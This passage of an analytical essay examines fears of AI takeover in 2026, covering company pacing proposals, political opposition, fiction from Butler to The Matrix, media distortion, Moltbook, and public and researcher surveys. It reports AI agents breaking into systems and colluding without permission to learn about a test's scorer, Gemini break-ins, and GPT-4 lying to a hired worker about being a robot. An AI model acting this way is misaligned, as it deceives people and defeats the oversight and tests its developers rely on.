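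Each company chose its own pause, and these short pauses did not stop the industry. By late November OpenAI was publishing measurements of GPT-6.2 and of a still stronger internal model. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 during the autumn. Mathur reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that "being at the frontier is priority zero". Kavukcuoglu credited AI's help with research for Google's recent progress, but said that people would continue to oversee it. A single company can evidently slow itself for weeks, but nobody has yet shown that a whole industry can slow down for a year.

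### The proposals of 30 November

Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for common rules on 30 November 2026, a few hours apart. OpenAI's essay, by Altman and Brockman, argues that people might lose control even of a perfectly aligned AI if it became too far advanced for them to understand. The company says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control of its future. The two proposals differ in what they would limit and who would decide:

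| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What to limit | Use of a much more capable model to develop its successor | How far superintelligence exceeds human ability |
| How | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | Thresholds that developers may cross only after showing that their safeguards are adequate |
| Who decides | Legislators, with agencies or licensed testers able to block training or release | AI companies, through shared standards |
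| What the company already does | Waits 14 days | Publishes its own measurements of its models |

OpenAI wants to define its thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another, the geometric mean is:

√(½ × ⅛) = ¼

Perplexity is 1 divided by this average, so here it is 4. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing at random among four words. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

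A company could use perplexity to check whether its rivals were keeping to an agreement, and Amodei has welcomed it as a step towards a common measure. But a limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. thezvi notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between the two models, because most of the improvement came from later stages of training, including learning to reason. Perplexity is also hard to compare between models that divide text into different units.

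Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. OpenAI does not specify where the first limit would be, who would verify that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. It proposes only that the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

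Anthropic's proposal would also need trustworthy inspectors. thezvi supports independent audits, but doubts that a law could define a risk report that companies couldn't easily manipulate. He also reports that the companies have not given outside evaluators all the access they promised, because they want to protect their trade secrets. These problems make an agreement harder to sustain. OpenAI says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. A company in that position has the same reason to cut precautions as the teams in the race model.

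### The Trump administration's position

The main political obstacle to a slowdown in the United States is President Trump. Stanciuc reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026) that Trump called people who wanted a slowdown a negative force, two days after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for one. Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees AI as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation so that the United States stays ahead. His allies describe the companies' warnings as exaggerated or self-serving. Savage Minds reports that Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and that Vice President JD Vance called them a "Trojan horse".

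If American AI carries almost no risk, the administration's position follows from the rival calculation, because a year's delay has almost no benefit and even a small chance that China gets ahead is a reason not to wait. If American AI carries a substantial risk, the conclusion depends on how much a delay would reduce it and how likely China is to catch up. The dispute is therefore partly about how dangerous American AI is, as well as about China. The companies may well have selfish motives, as both Trump's allies and Karpf suspect, but this doesn't settle how dangerous their products are.

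Garekar thought in September that Congress was unlikely to pass significant safety laws before a major incident. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks and report serious incidents, and California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks. But Business Standard points out that none of these laws limits how quickly models can improve.

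The administration has been more willing to discuss controls inside companies. On 3 December its AI task force met representatives of the six companies that had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as the agents did in July. They could make each new model safer, but the companies did not agree to limit how soon the next one arrives.

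## How fiction and news present the fear

People were proposing to stop machines from ruling humanity long before computers existed. Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand, made a well-known early proposal in a letter he sent to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863. Later writers kept his fear of servitude but changed who the masters would be, how they would gain power and whether people would notice.

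### From Butler to *The Matrix*

In the letter, *Darwin among the Machines*, Butler applied the theory of evolution to technology. He expected machines to surpass people eventually, because people keep improving them. People would then be to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought the machines would treat people kindly, because machines could not reproduce without human help. Coulson made much the same argument 163 years later in the comparison with farm animals.

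Butler thought the servitude had already begun, since more people every day spent their working lives tending machines. He called for every machine to be destroyed, and said that if people found this impossible, that proved they were already slaves. This makes his argument hard to test, because he counts any dependence as servitude, which would include people's dependence on clothes.

In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler paid more attention to speed. The narrator visits a country whose people long ago destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years, after a civil war over whether to do so had killed about half of them. The scholar who persuaded them feared "the extraordinary rapidity" with which machines were changing, not any existing machine, and wanted people to check their progress while they still could. Amodei's case for pacing has a similar structure. It is uncertain how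 much of this Butler believed, because he was writing satire and has a rival scholar reply that machines are merely extra limbs.

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921, the machines are slaves who revolt against humans. They are artificial workers, made of something like flesh, and a factory sells them all over the world. Čapek called them robots, from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. They then discover that they still need human knowledge. One of the human characters has burned the formula for making robots, so they beg Alquist to rediscover it.

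In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, argued that machines able to learn from experience would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", as Big Issue quotes him, and that people should therefore expect machines to take control. He cited Butler's *Erewhon* for how this might happen. The machines in *Erewhon* improve because people keep redesigning them, whereas Turing thought machines would improve by learning and by talking to one another, and would never die. In a radio broadcast that year, he suggested that people might keep such machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments.

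In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine could act so fast that its operators would understand a mistake only when it was too late to correct it, just as a driver may see a wall too late to stop. They therefore had to be sure in advance that the machine's purpose was the one they really wanted. The danger he described comes from the difference in speed, not from a grievance or a wish to rule, so his essay is closer to modern alignment research than any of the stories are.

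Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) takes place long after people banned thinking machines in a revolt called the Butlerian Jihad, a name that many readers take as a tribute to Samuel Butler. One character explains that people had once handed their thinking to machines in the hope of becoming free, but she says this only allowed "other men with machines to enslave them". The masters she describes are human, as they are in the coups that Davidson and colleagues fear. In later novels by Herbert's son and a co-author, the machines themselves were the rulers.

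In *The Matrix* (1999), machines have enslaved most humans and keep them in a simulation of a world that no longer exists, while the people are "unknowingly serving as batteries" (IT Brew, 2026). Using people as batteries would not work, but the film still raises the question of whether someone might choose to live this way. One character, Cypher, learns the truth and betrays his friends in return for a comfortable life back in the simulation, choosing to become like one of Sparrow's contented pets.

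Some superior minds in fiction want nothing from people. *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it* (Gray, 2026) begins with *Roadside Picnic*, a 1972 Soviet novel by Arkady and Boris Strugatsky. In the novel, aliens visit Earth for two days, show no interest in its inhabitants and leave behind dangerous objects that may be their litter. If human labour became worthless to AI, AI might resemble the Strugatskys' visitors more than Čapek's rebel robots.

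### Why stories of obedient servants become stories of revolt

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how people imagine AI, surveyed about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), they sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear:

| Hope | Paired fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI helps people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose their identity in the process |
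| Ease: nobody has to work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more |
| Gratification: AI satisfies people's desires | Alienation: people no longer need one another |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns against its owners |

Each hope depends on people staying in control, and the fears are about what might happen if they don't. A general with a robot army can hope to dominate his enemies as long as the robots obey him, but their strength makes them dangerous if they stop obeying.

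Stories of machine revolt mirror the wish for perfect servants. A servant that needs instructions for every step saves its master little effort. One that understands what its master wants, plans ahead and works alone is far more useful, but it can also plan for its own ends. Wiener noticed the same problem in slavery in 1960. Slave-owners wanted their slaves to be both intelligent and completely obedient, and he thought the two did not go together.

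Cave and Dihal's classification is an interpretation, and other scholars could have sorted the same works differently. Most of the works came from English-speaking countries. The pairing of hope and fear shows why people who dream of tireless workers so often imagine a rebellion, but not whether real AI systems would rebel. It also suggests that the hope and the fear are about the same product. Companies sell agents that work for hours without supervision because customers want to write fewer instructions, and this independence also worries researchers such as Christiano.

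### How a warning changes as it spreads

Coulson's essay is a recent example of fiction entering the news and then returning as something else. He wrote it for *The European* in November 2026, the *Express* reported it, and Hohmann reprinted part of that report in a newsletter:

| Source | Wording | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Coulson's essay | "My fear is that AI slowly domesticates us" | A fear, with several uses of "might" |
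| *Express* report | People "could ultimately be compelled" to exercise for electricity | A possibility |
| Hohmann's headline | A professor "predicts AI will 'enslave humanity like animals'" | A prediction |
| Hohmann's comment | Films are "signals from the Luciferian class of things to come" | A plan that somebody is carrying out |

The *Express* kept Coulson's caution fairly well. Most of the changes came in the newsletter, where Hohmann replaced "could" with "will" in the headline and introduced Coulson, a zoologist, as "an expert on the technology". He also set the story beside that week's outages at airlines and banks, which were not part of Coulson's argument. In his summary, he wrote that people would become "useless eaters" apart from the work they did for machines. The Nazis used that phrase, and it leaves out most of Coulson's point about why AI would keep people.

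Coulson, a scientist, had ended his essay by joking that *The Matrix* might be at risk of becoming a documentary. Hohmann, a newsletter writer, believes that Hollywood uses films to announce hidden agendas, so he took the essay's resemblance to the film as a sign of what was coming. But Coulson had borrowed the image from the film, so the resemblance added no evidence about AI.

Journalists told a similar story about another Oxford researcher a decade earlier. Stuart Armstrong, later better known for his work on AI races and alignment, worried that people would lose control to machines that followed badly worded orders. HuffPost UK's *Artificial Intelligence Poses 'Extinction Risk' To Humanity Says Oxford University's Stuart Armstrong* had a second headline about computers that could "enslave humanity", followed by "(Or They'll Just Kill Us.)". HotHardware's *Oxford Professor Says Future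 AI Could Enslave Humans* opened by describing computers that would wipe out mankind despite good intentions. TimesLIVE's *'Machines will take over and destroy us'* (2015) also led with destruction.

Armstrong's words fit neither headline very well. He told *The Telegraph* that once machines are smarter than humans, "we'll be handing them the steering wheel". This describes a loss of control, which doesn't necessarily mean slavery or death. Editors had turned his warning into stories about servitude and extinction, so readers of different sites would have disagreed about what he feared.

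In 2026 the Greek news site Madata went further, reporting in *Οι προειδοποιήσεις για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* that people could go from masters to servants in under 24 hours. The story came, via another Greek site, from the *Daily Mail*, which had asked AI chatbots to describe such a takeover minute by minute. Madata told readers that leading figures in AI considered this one of the most likely outcomes, and treated Christiano's three years as the optimistic timetable. Christiano gave no such ranking. Chatbots have learned from a great deal of science fiction and will normally produce such a scenario when asked, so their answers are not forecasts.

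Headlines about the attack on Hugging Face had a firmer basis, because they described a real event. *The Economist* wrote that "a horde of AI agents conspired against their creators". The agents did work together without permission, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to get information about a test's scorer, which few readers would guess from the word "conspired". In *Is AI becoming feral?*, the Oxford researchers Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez instead call technology that slips out of control "feral", a metaphor Boudry also uses. Feral animals can do damage without conspiring. Goats that settlers brought to islands, for example, went feral and destroyed the vegetation.

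Their other example is the printing press. Its early users wanted a cheaper way to make books, and within decades reformers were using it to challenge the Church and encourage revolt. Rulers eventually brought the new Bibles under their own authority. In this comparison, a machine can contribute to serious harm without being hostile, and society can recover. But the comparison may understate what is new about agents that choose their own steps, since people decided what presses printed.

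### Moltbook, the forum for AI agents

In late January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post, though people could watch. Within days the site reported about 1.5 million registered agents, some of which appeared to found a religion, complain about their owners and discuss how to talk in private. In one widely shared post, an account named "evil" accused people of having used AI as slaves and announced that the age of humans would end.

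Almost anyone could have written that post. The security firm Wiz examined the site and found that about 17,000 people had registered the 1.5 million agents:

1,500,000 agents ÷ 17,000 people ≈ 88 agents per person

The site could not reliably check whether an account belonged to an AI system or to a person with a simple script. Wiz also found a security flaw that let outsiders take over accounts and alter posts. Even a real AI agent might have written about revolution because its owner told it to, or because its model had learned from stories in which robots talk that way.

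Moltbook was therefore poor evidence of AI systems' goals. It did show that many agents could exchange text on a shared site, including instructions that other agents might follow, which is a security problem. Although the forum made a much better story about machine rebellion, the board the agents used in the July attack is much stronger evidence of machines acting without permission, because investigators could examine those agents' records.

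### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained his reasons on X. He was 28 and had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. *Exploitation Machines* (Saunders, 2026) reproduces several of the posts and a headline reporting 100 million views.

Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He expected superhuman systems that could hack anything and "acquire real power and resources". He added that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives speak more mildly in public than in private.

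His statement links danger to speed more directly than most of the fiction does, but it is about death, not slavery. Saunders used a more familiar image in his essay's subtitle, "We'll make great pets". After Coxon appeared on *The Daily Show* on 5 October, Memphis Magazine's *Anti-Artificial* compared the danger to a real-life *Terminator* film, but described Coxon's calm manner as more frightening than any robot with a gun. The interview also covered a "utopia" in which nobody has a job, which is closer to gradual disempowerment than to *The Terminator*.

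Journalists also mixed up who had said what. Saunders reports Coxon's estimate as a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within four years. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, separately put the chance above 10% within a decade. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept the researcher and the departing employee apart in its headline, but Plant Based News' *Artificial Intelligence* stated that Hubinger had quit in protest. The difference affects the numbers as well as the names. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over four years would amount to about 23% over ten:

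1 − 0.9^(10/4) ≈ 23%

Elon Musk dismissed Coxon's words as a smear or a trap, according to Arab News' *Democracy is in retreat and its adversaries on the rise*. Senator Bernie Sanders replied by quoting Musk's own warnings. Musk had compared AI research to "summoning the demon" in 2014, called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons in 2018, and in 2025 still put the chance of "annihilation by killer robots" at 10% to 20%. Sanders asked whether Musk's billions of dollars in AI investments had changed his mind. Musk nevertheless endorsed Amodei's call for pacing the same month.

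Coxon had seen how two leading companies work, so he is a good witness to the atmosphere inside them and to what colleagues say in private. His job taught him less about how likely a takeover is. An expert on training models can still be wrong about what those models will do in the world, and so can his colleagues, however sincere they are.

### Whether the fear is marketing

Coxon wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" because critics often say such warnings are one. A company that warns its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful. Altman has described the best outcome of AI as so good that "you sound crazy talking about it" and the worst as "lights out for all of us", according to Big Issue. Both statements make his company's work sound like the most important in the world.

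The science writer Philip Ball believes the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity, and in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* he calls on people to challenge it. His claim is wrong as an account of where the story came from, because Butler, Turing and Wiener were all writing before there was an AI industry. It is more plausible as an explanation of why the story is so prominent now, because a chief executive can get far more attention than a novelist or a mathematician.

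Semafor's *View* argues against the claim that warnings about AI are marketing, because many of the field's most senior figures were already worried by 2019, before AI was a multibillion-dollar industry with products to sell. The writer thinks people such as Amodei sincerely believe both their warnings of danger and their promises to end poverty and disease. But people who were sincere early on could still exaggerate later, and a sincere belief can also be convenient for the person who holds it.

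A better test of the marketing theory is whether companies' warnings hurt their own business. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed models and asked for rules that would limit their own research. A company that wanted only to look powerful could have kept releasing models. But critics such as Le Pogam point out that rules may hurt smaller rivals more. Musk's first response to Coxon also doesn't fit the marketing theory well, since he had so much AI to sell that he had a reason to welcome the publicity.

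None of this evidence shows how dangerous AI is, just as a drug company's exaggerations about a medicine's strength don't show whether it has fatal side effects. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, argue that the public funds and fuels this technology and should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that call it an existential risk. This conclusion holds whether or not the companies are sincere.

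### Whether people are projecting themselves onto machines

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks fears of AI are mostly fears of capitalism. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), he considered Musk's thought experiment in which an AI that picks strawberries destroys civilisation by covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that technology companies already behave like this, pursuing growth without asking whether they should. He said they lack insight, the ability to recognise and question one's own thinking. He argued that entrepreneurs who live by ruthless competition assume an intelligent machine would compete just as ruthlessly.

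Others attribute the fear to older habits of conquest. In Computer Weekly's *Challenging AI hype narratives with director Valerie Veatch*, Veatch, who directed a documentary about the history of AI, dismisses both optimists and pessimists. She thinks they share a post-colonial and male fantasy about what a "self-conscious slave" would do with its power. *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?*, an article by the American campaign group Rise for Animals, traces the fear to how people treat animals on farms and in laboratories. In its account, people who use less intelligent animals as they like now imagine something more intelligent doing the same to them.

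The historian Yuval Noah Harari has turned that comparison into a warning about gradual disempowerment. In a podcast interview reported by Plant Based News, he described a cow that dies because changes in the bond market bankrupt its owner, a cause the cow could never understand. Harari thinks that AI could build a financial system too complex for any human to understand, and that within ten years "we could be the cows". The AI systems he describes need not be evil or imitate human conquerors, so the charge of projecting cruelty does not apply.

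Harari has been less careful with other stories. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) opens with his account of how OpenAI's GPT-4, unable to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep robots off websites, went to a site where people sell small services and hired someone to help. In the actual 2023 test, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that year, a human tester suggested using the hiring site and carried out the model's instructions there. The model did lie when the worker asked whether it was a robot, saying it had poor eyesight. But leaving out the tester makes it seem that the model escaped on its own initiative, when it had lied in response to prompts.

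Quanta Magazine's essay argues that such stories reveal more about people than about language models. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* makes much the same evolutionary argument as Boudry. Will Roper, the head of an engineering company, told IT Brew that people are personifying what is basically mathematics, though he worries about computer viruses that learn to fight back.

These critics may be right about why people find the fear gripping, but the reason people believe something doesn't determine whether it is true. Omohundro's chess robot and Wiener's machine, for example, could be dangerous without human instincts or commercial motives.

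Chiang's comparison can even support the worry. If companies already cause harm by pursuing a narrow goal, they show that this can happen without hatred or consciousness. Companies also need employees, who can refuse orders, and courts can break companies up. An AI system that did the employees' work would remove the first limit. Its drive for growth could come from the companies training it, since they would be competing for customers.

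Varoufakis (2026), a Greek economist and former finance minister, argues in *AI and the false consciousness trap* that treating chatbots as if they had human traits increases the power of "techlords", the people who own the technology. He predicts that people will have "enthusiastically" consented to their own slavery. This is closer to Herbert's fear than Butler's, because the masters would be other people.

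### Whether the fear distracts from present harms

Veatch also argues that talk of superintelligence hides what AI does now. Computer Weekly lists the exploitation of workers who label data and the environmental damage from data centres. On this view, legislators who focus on the prospect of machines ruling humans have less time for underpaid workers in Kenya or a polluting power plant in Memphis.

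In *Forging Better Futures*, his last lecture on "AI as Overlord" at Gresham College, Matt Jones (2026) said that fears of domestication and replacement deserve to be taken seriously, but asked whether the overlord had become "a spell". He suspects that such a dramatic story might stop people noticing quieter ways in which AI is already changing them. Kulveit and colleagues worry about some of these quieter changes, so attention to a sudden takeover could distract people from a gradual loss of influence.

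Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to adjust the analysis to suit the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various AI risks worried them.

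People who read the catastrophe headlines became more worried about catastrophe, but their concern about immediate harms such as bias stayed high. It should have fallen if the headlines had distracted them. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones.

The experiments are good evidence that people can worry about both at once, at least just after reading a few headlines. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because they did not measure how editors, legislators or research funders divide their attention. A newspaper has one front page and a parliament has limited time, so one subject can crowd out another even if readers still care about both. The experiments also took place before the incidents of 2026, at a time when catastrophe was easier to dismiss as science fiction.

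Some measures would address both kinds of harm. For example, an outside auditor with access to a company's models could look for discrimination and for signs that a model deceives its testers. But limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement would do almost nothing for low-paid data workers, so in some cases the two causes still have to compete for political support.

In a September 2026 essay, Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, asked whether admitting danger raises anxiety. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that it may, since people who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it. But reporting concern on a questionnaire is different from losing sleep, and the experiments did not follow participants long enough to see whether the concern lasted. Keeping quiet has drawbacks too. Google's months of silence about Gemini's break-ins may have spared the public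 some worry, but they also prevented anyone outside the company from pressing it for better safeguards.

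## What surveys show about public and expert belief

Pollsters questioned thousands of Americans about AI in September and October 2026, in the weeks after Coxon resigned and Amodei called for pacing. Most thought AI was developing too fast, and most saw at least a moderate risk that it would destroy humanity. But the questions that news outlets reported were about death, harm and control, not servitude, so they don't show how many people fear that AI will enslave humanity.

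### Destruction, loss of control and rule by AI

YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for people to control. At least 10% therefore thought people were likely to lose control of AI but did not think it likely to destroy humanity. Some of them may have pictured machines ruling people, and others a trading program that no one could stop.

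Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) summarizes these answers by saying that about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk". The three groups add up to 63%, but more than half of those people chose a stronger answer than "moderate".

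The two polls are hard to reconcile. In 2025, 53% chose "likely", while in 2026, 37% chose "significant" or "almost certain". A risk can be significant without being likely, so the 2026 figure should have been higher. Many respondents probably use "somewhat likely" loosely, to mean that something could happen. People may instead have become less worried, though that would be surprising in the year of the attack on Hugging Face.

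YouGov also interviewed 2,051 American adults for CBS News between 16 and 18 September 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that a majority worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others.

Survey questions about extinction don't measure belief in enslavement, because someone who expects AI to keep humans comfortable but under its control should answer no when asked whether AI will destroy humanity.

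### Whether people would accept a handover

Critics of handing control to AI say voters would hate it. A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, gives this claim some support. About 8 in 10 American adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But the question didn't include any benefit in return for giving up control. Some of the same people might vote for Scott Alexander's imaginary AI candidate, which promises to save lives.

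Researchers at IE University in Spain asked a more direct question in 2021. They asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about giving some of the seats in their national parliament to an AI with access to their data. The answers varied widely:

| Country or region | Answer |
|---|---|
| China | 75% in favour |
| Spain | 66% in favour |
| Europe overall | 51% in favour |
| United States | 60% against |
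| Britain | 69% against |

The survey included about 250 people per country, so each national figure could easily be six points too high or too low. It also took place before ChatGPT existed, and some people may have been expressing contempt for their politicians rather than trust in software. Giving AI some seats is closer to delegating power than to surrendering it, provided that voters can take the seats back. Still, the answers are a reason not to assume that people everywhere would reject government by AI.

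### Slowing, pausing and banning

In autumn 2026, support for slower development depended partly on the choices that pollsters offered. Ipsos questioned 1,277 American adults online for Reuters over four days ending on 20 September, as The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports. Its results, and those of two other pollsters, were:

| Pollster | Choice | Result |
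|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, published in October | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| Ipsos, September | Slowing down would be good or bad | 55% and 13%, with the rest unsure or not answering |
| Public First, September | Pause development or continue | 48% and 31%, with 22% unsure |

More people thought AI was moving too fast than wanted to pause it. These answers are consistent, since people can want AI development to slow down without wanting it to stop. CBS News also found a preference for slowing AI down, with very few people wanting to stop it completely.

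Most respondents to the CBS poll also thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China. But when Ipsos asked which mattered more, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. Neither result shows whether people would accept a slowdown that made AI only slightly safer or that let China take a long lead.

Trump opposes a slowdown, but not all of his own side agrees. About half of Republicans and about three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In the Politico poll, 44% of people on the right wanted a pause and 40% wanted development to continue, compared with 58% and 28% on the left.

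A ban on superintelligence goes further than a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill for one in September 2026, Common Dreams reports. Polls about such a ban go back at least to 2023, when Mind Matters' *New Poll Says Most People Don't Want "Super AI"* (2023) described one, and campaigners have commissioned several since. In January 2025, YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that wants a ban, and 60% favoured outlawing AI smarter than people. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

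The British and American figures are similar but come from different questions. The American 64% includes people who would allow superintelligence once developers had shown that it was safe, which is close to what OpenAI says it wants. Only the rest of the 64% favour a permanent ban. Campaigners also choose which questions to ask, though that does not make the answers false.

### Concern, likelihood and priority

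People can worry about AI without thinking about machines taking over. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 57% rated its risks to society as high. Half also thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. *Humankind Is Already Losing Control Of AI. We Need A Plan* (Gold, 2026) also cites the first two figures.

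Pew asked about concern and excitement about AI in 25 countries that spring. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited. The United States and Italy had the highest shares, at about half, and South Korea had the lowest, at 16%. These differences may reflect how much people in each country expect to gain from AI, or how far they trust their governments to regulate it. They do not show how many people in each country expect AI to rule humanity.

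People can have mixed reasons for worrying about AI. In an interview that accompanied the AP-NORC poll, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also brought up *The Terminator*. Either worry could lead him to tell a pollster that AI was moving too fast.

Asking people how important something is also differs from asking them to rank it. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers as wanted it to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Respondents could call both very important. If they had to choose one, the results might look very different.

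### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts asked respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in the 2023 wording quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

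| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who took part | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |
| Year by which there is a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated | 2116 | 2098 |

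The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey. It also reports that when AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the extinction question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least a 25% chance.

The mean is higher than the median because some researchers gave much higher estimates than most. For example, if five people answered 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, their median would be 10% and their mean 18.2%. A journalist could therefore accurately report either number in a headline.

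The median doubled between the two surveys, but opinion may have changed less than that suggests. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small group in the middle changes its answer. The mean rose by only about two points, and different people took part each time.

The question groups subordination with death, so a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone and one who expects it to rule everyone cruelly could both answer 30%. A third, who expects people to hand control to AI permanently but live comfortably, might not count that outcome because it is less severe than extinction. The 10% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI will come to rule people.

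Small changes in wording can also change answers substantially. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, yet the researchers expected full automation of occupations to come 56 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey as a framing effect. If wording changes researchers' answers this much on a question about their own field, their answers about extinction may be just as sensitive to it.

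### Who answered, and who did not

AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses for the 2024 survey and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake. A low response rate does not necessarily bias a survey, but it can if people who worry about AI are keener to reply. Suppose that 51% of those who replied gave at least a 10% chance of disaster, but only 30% of those who ignored the invitation would have done so. The share among everyone invited would then be:

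(10% × 51%) + (90% × 30%) ≈ 32%

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that people underestimate how sound the method is because of misunderstandings. Her team offered participants $50 and told them little about the questions in advance, so that people without a special interest in AI risk would also take part. That should reduce any such bias, but nobody knows what the nine-tenths of researchers who didn't take part think.

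The survey may also miss people with the most direct knowledge. Leading AI companies now publish less in the journals and conferences where AI Impacts looked for researchers, so their employees are probably under-represented. The answers were collected more than a year and a half before the attack on Hugging Face.

In a newer and much smaller poll, Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. Almost 40% wanted to slow down the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*,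 reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop development, apparently in the same poll. Even if the 103 researchers were a random sample, a result of 40% would have a margin of error of about nine points in either direction.

### What researchers worry about most

Researchers who take extinction seriously do not always consider it their main concern. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought the possibility that AI could help spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and about 70% did about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Only 46% said so about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

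Portfolio also describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This does not contradict AI Impacts, because a person can think a disaster has a 10% chance of happening some day and still worry more about a nearer problem.

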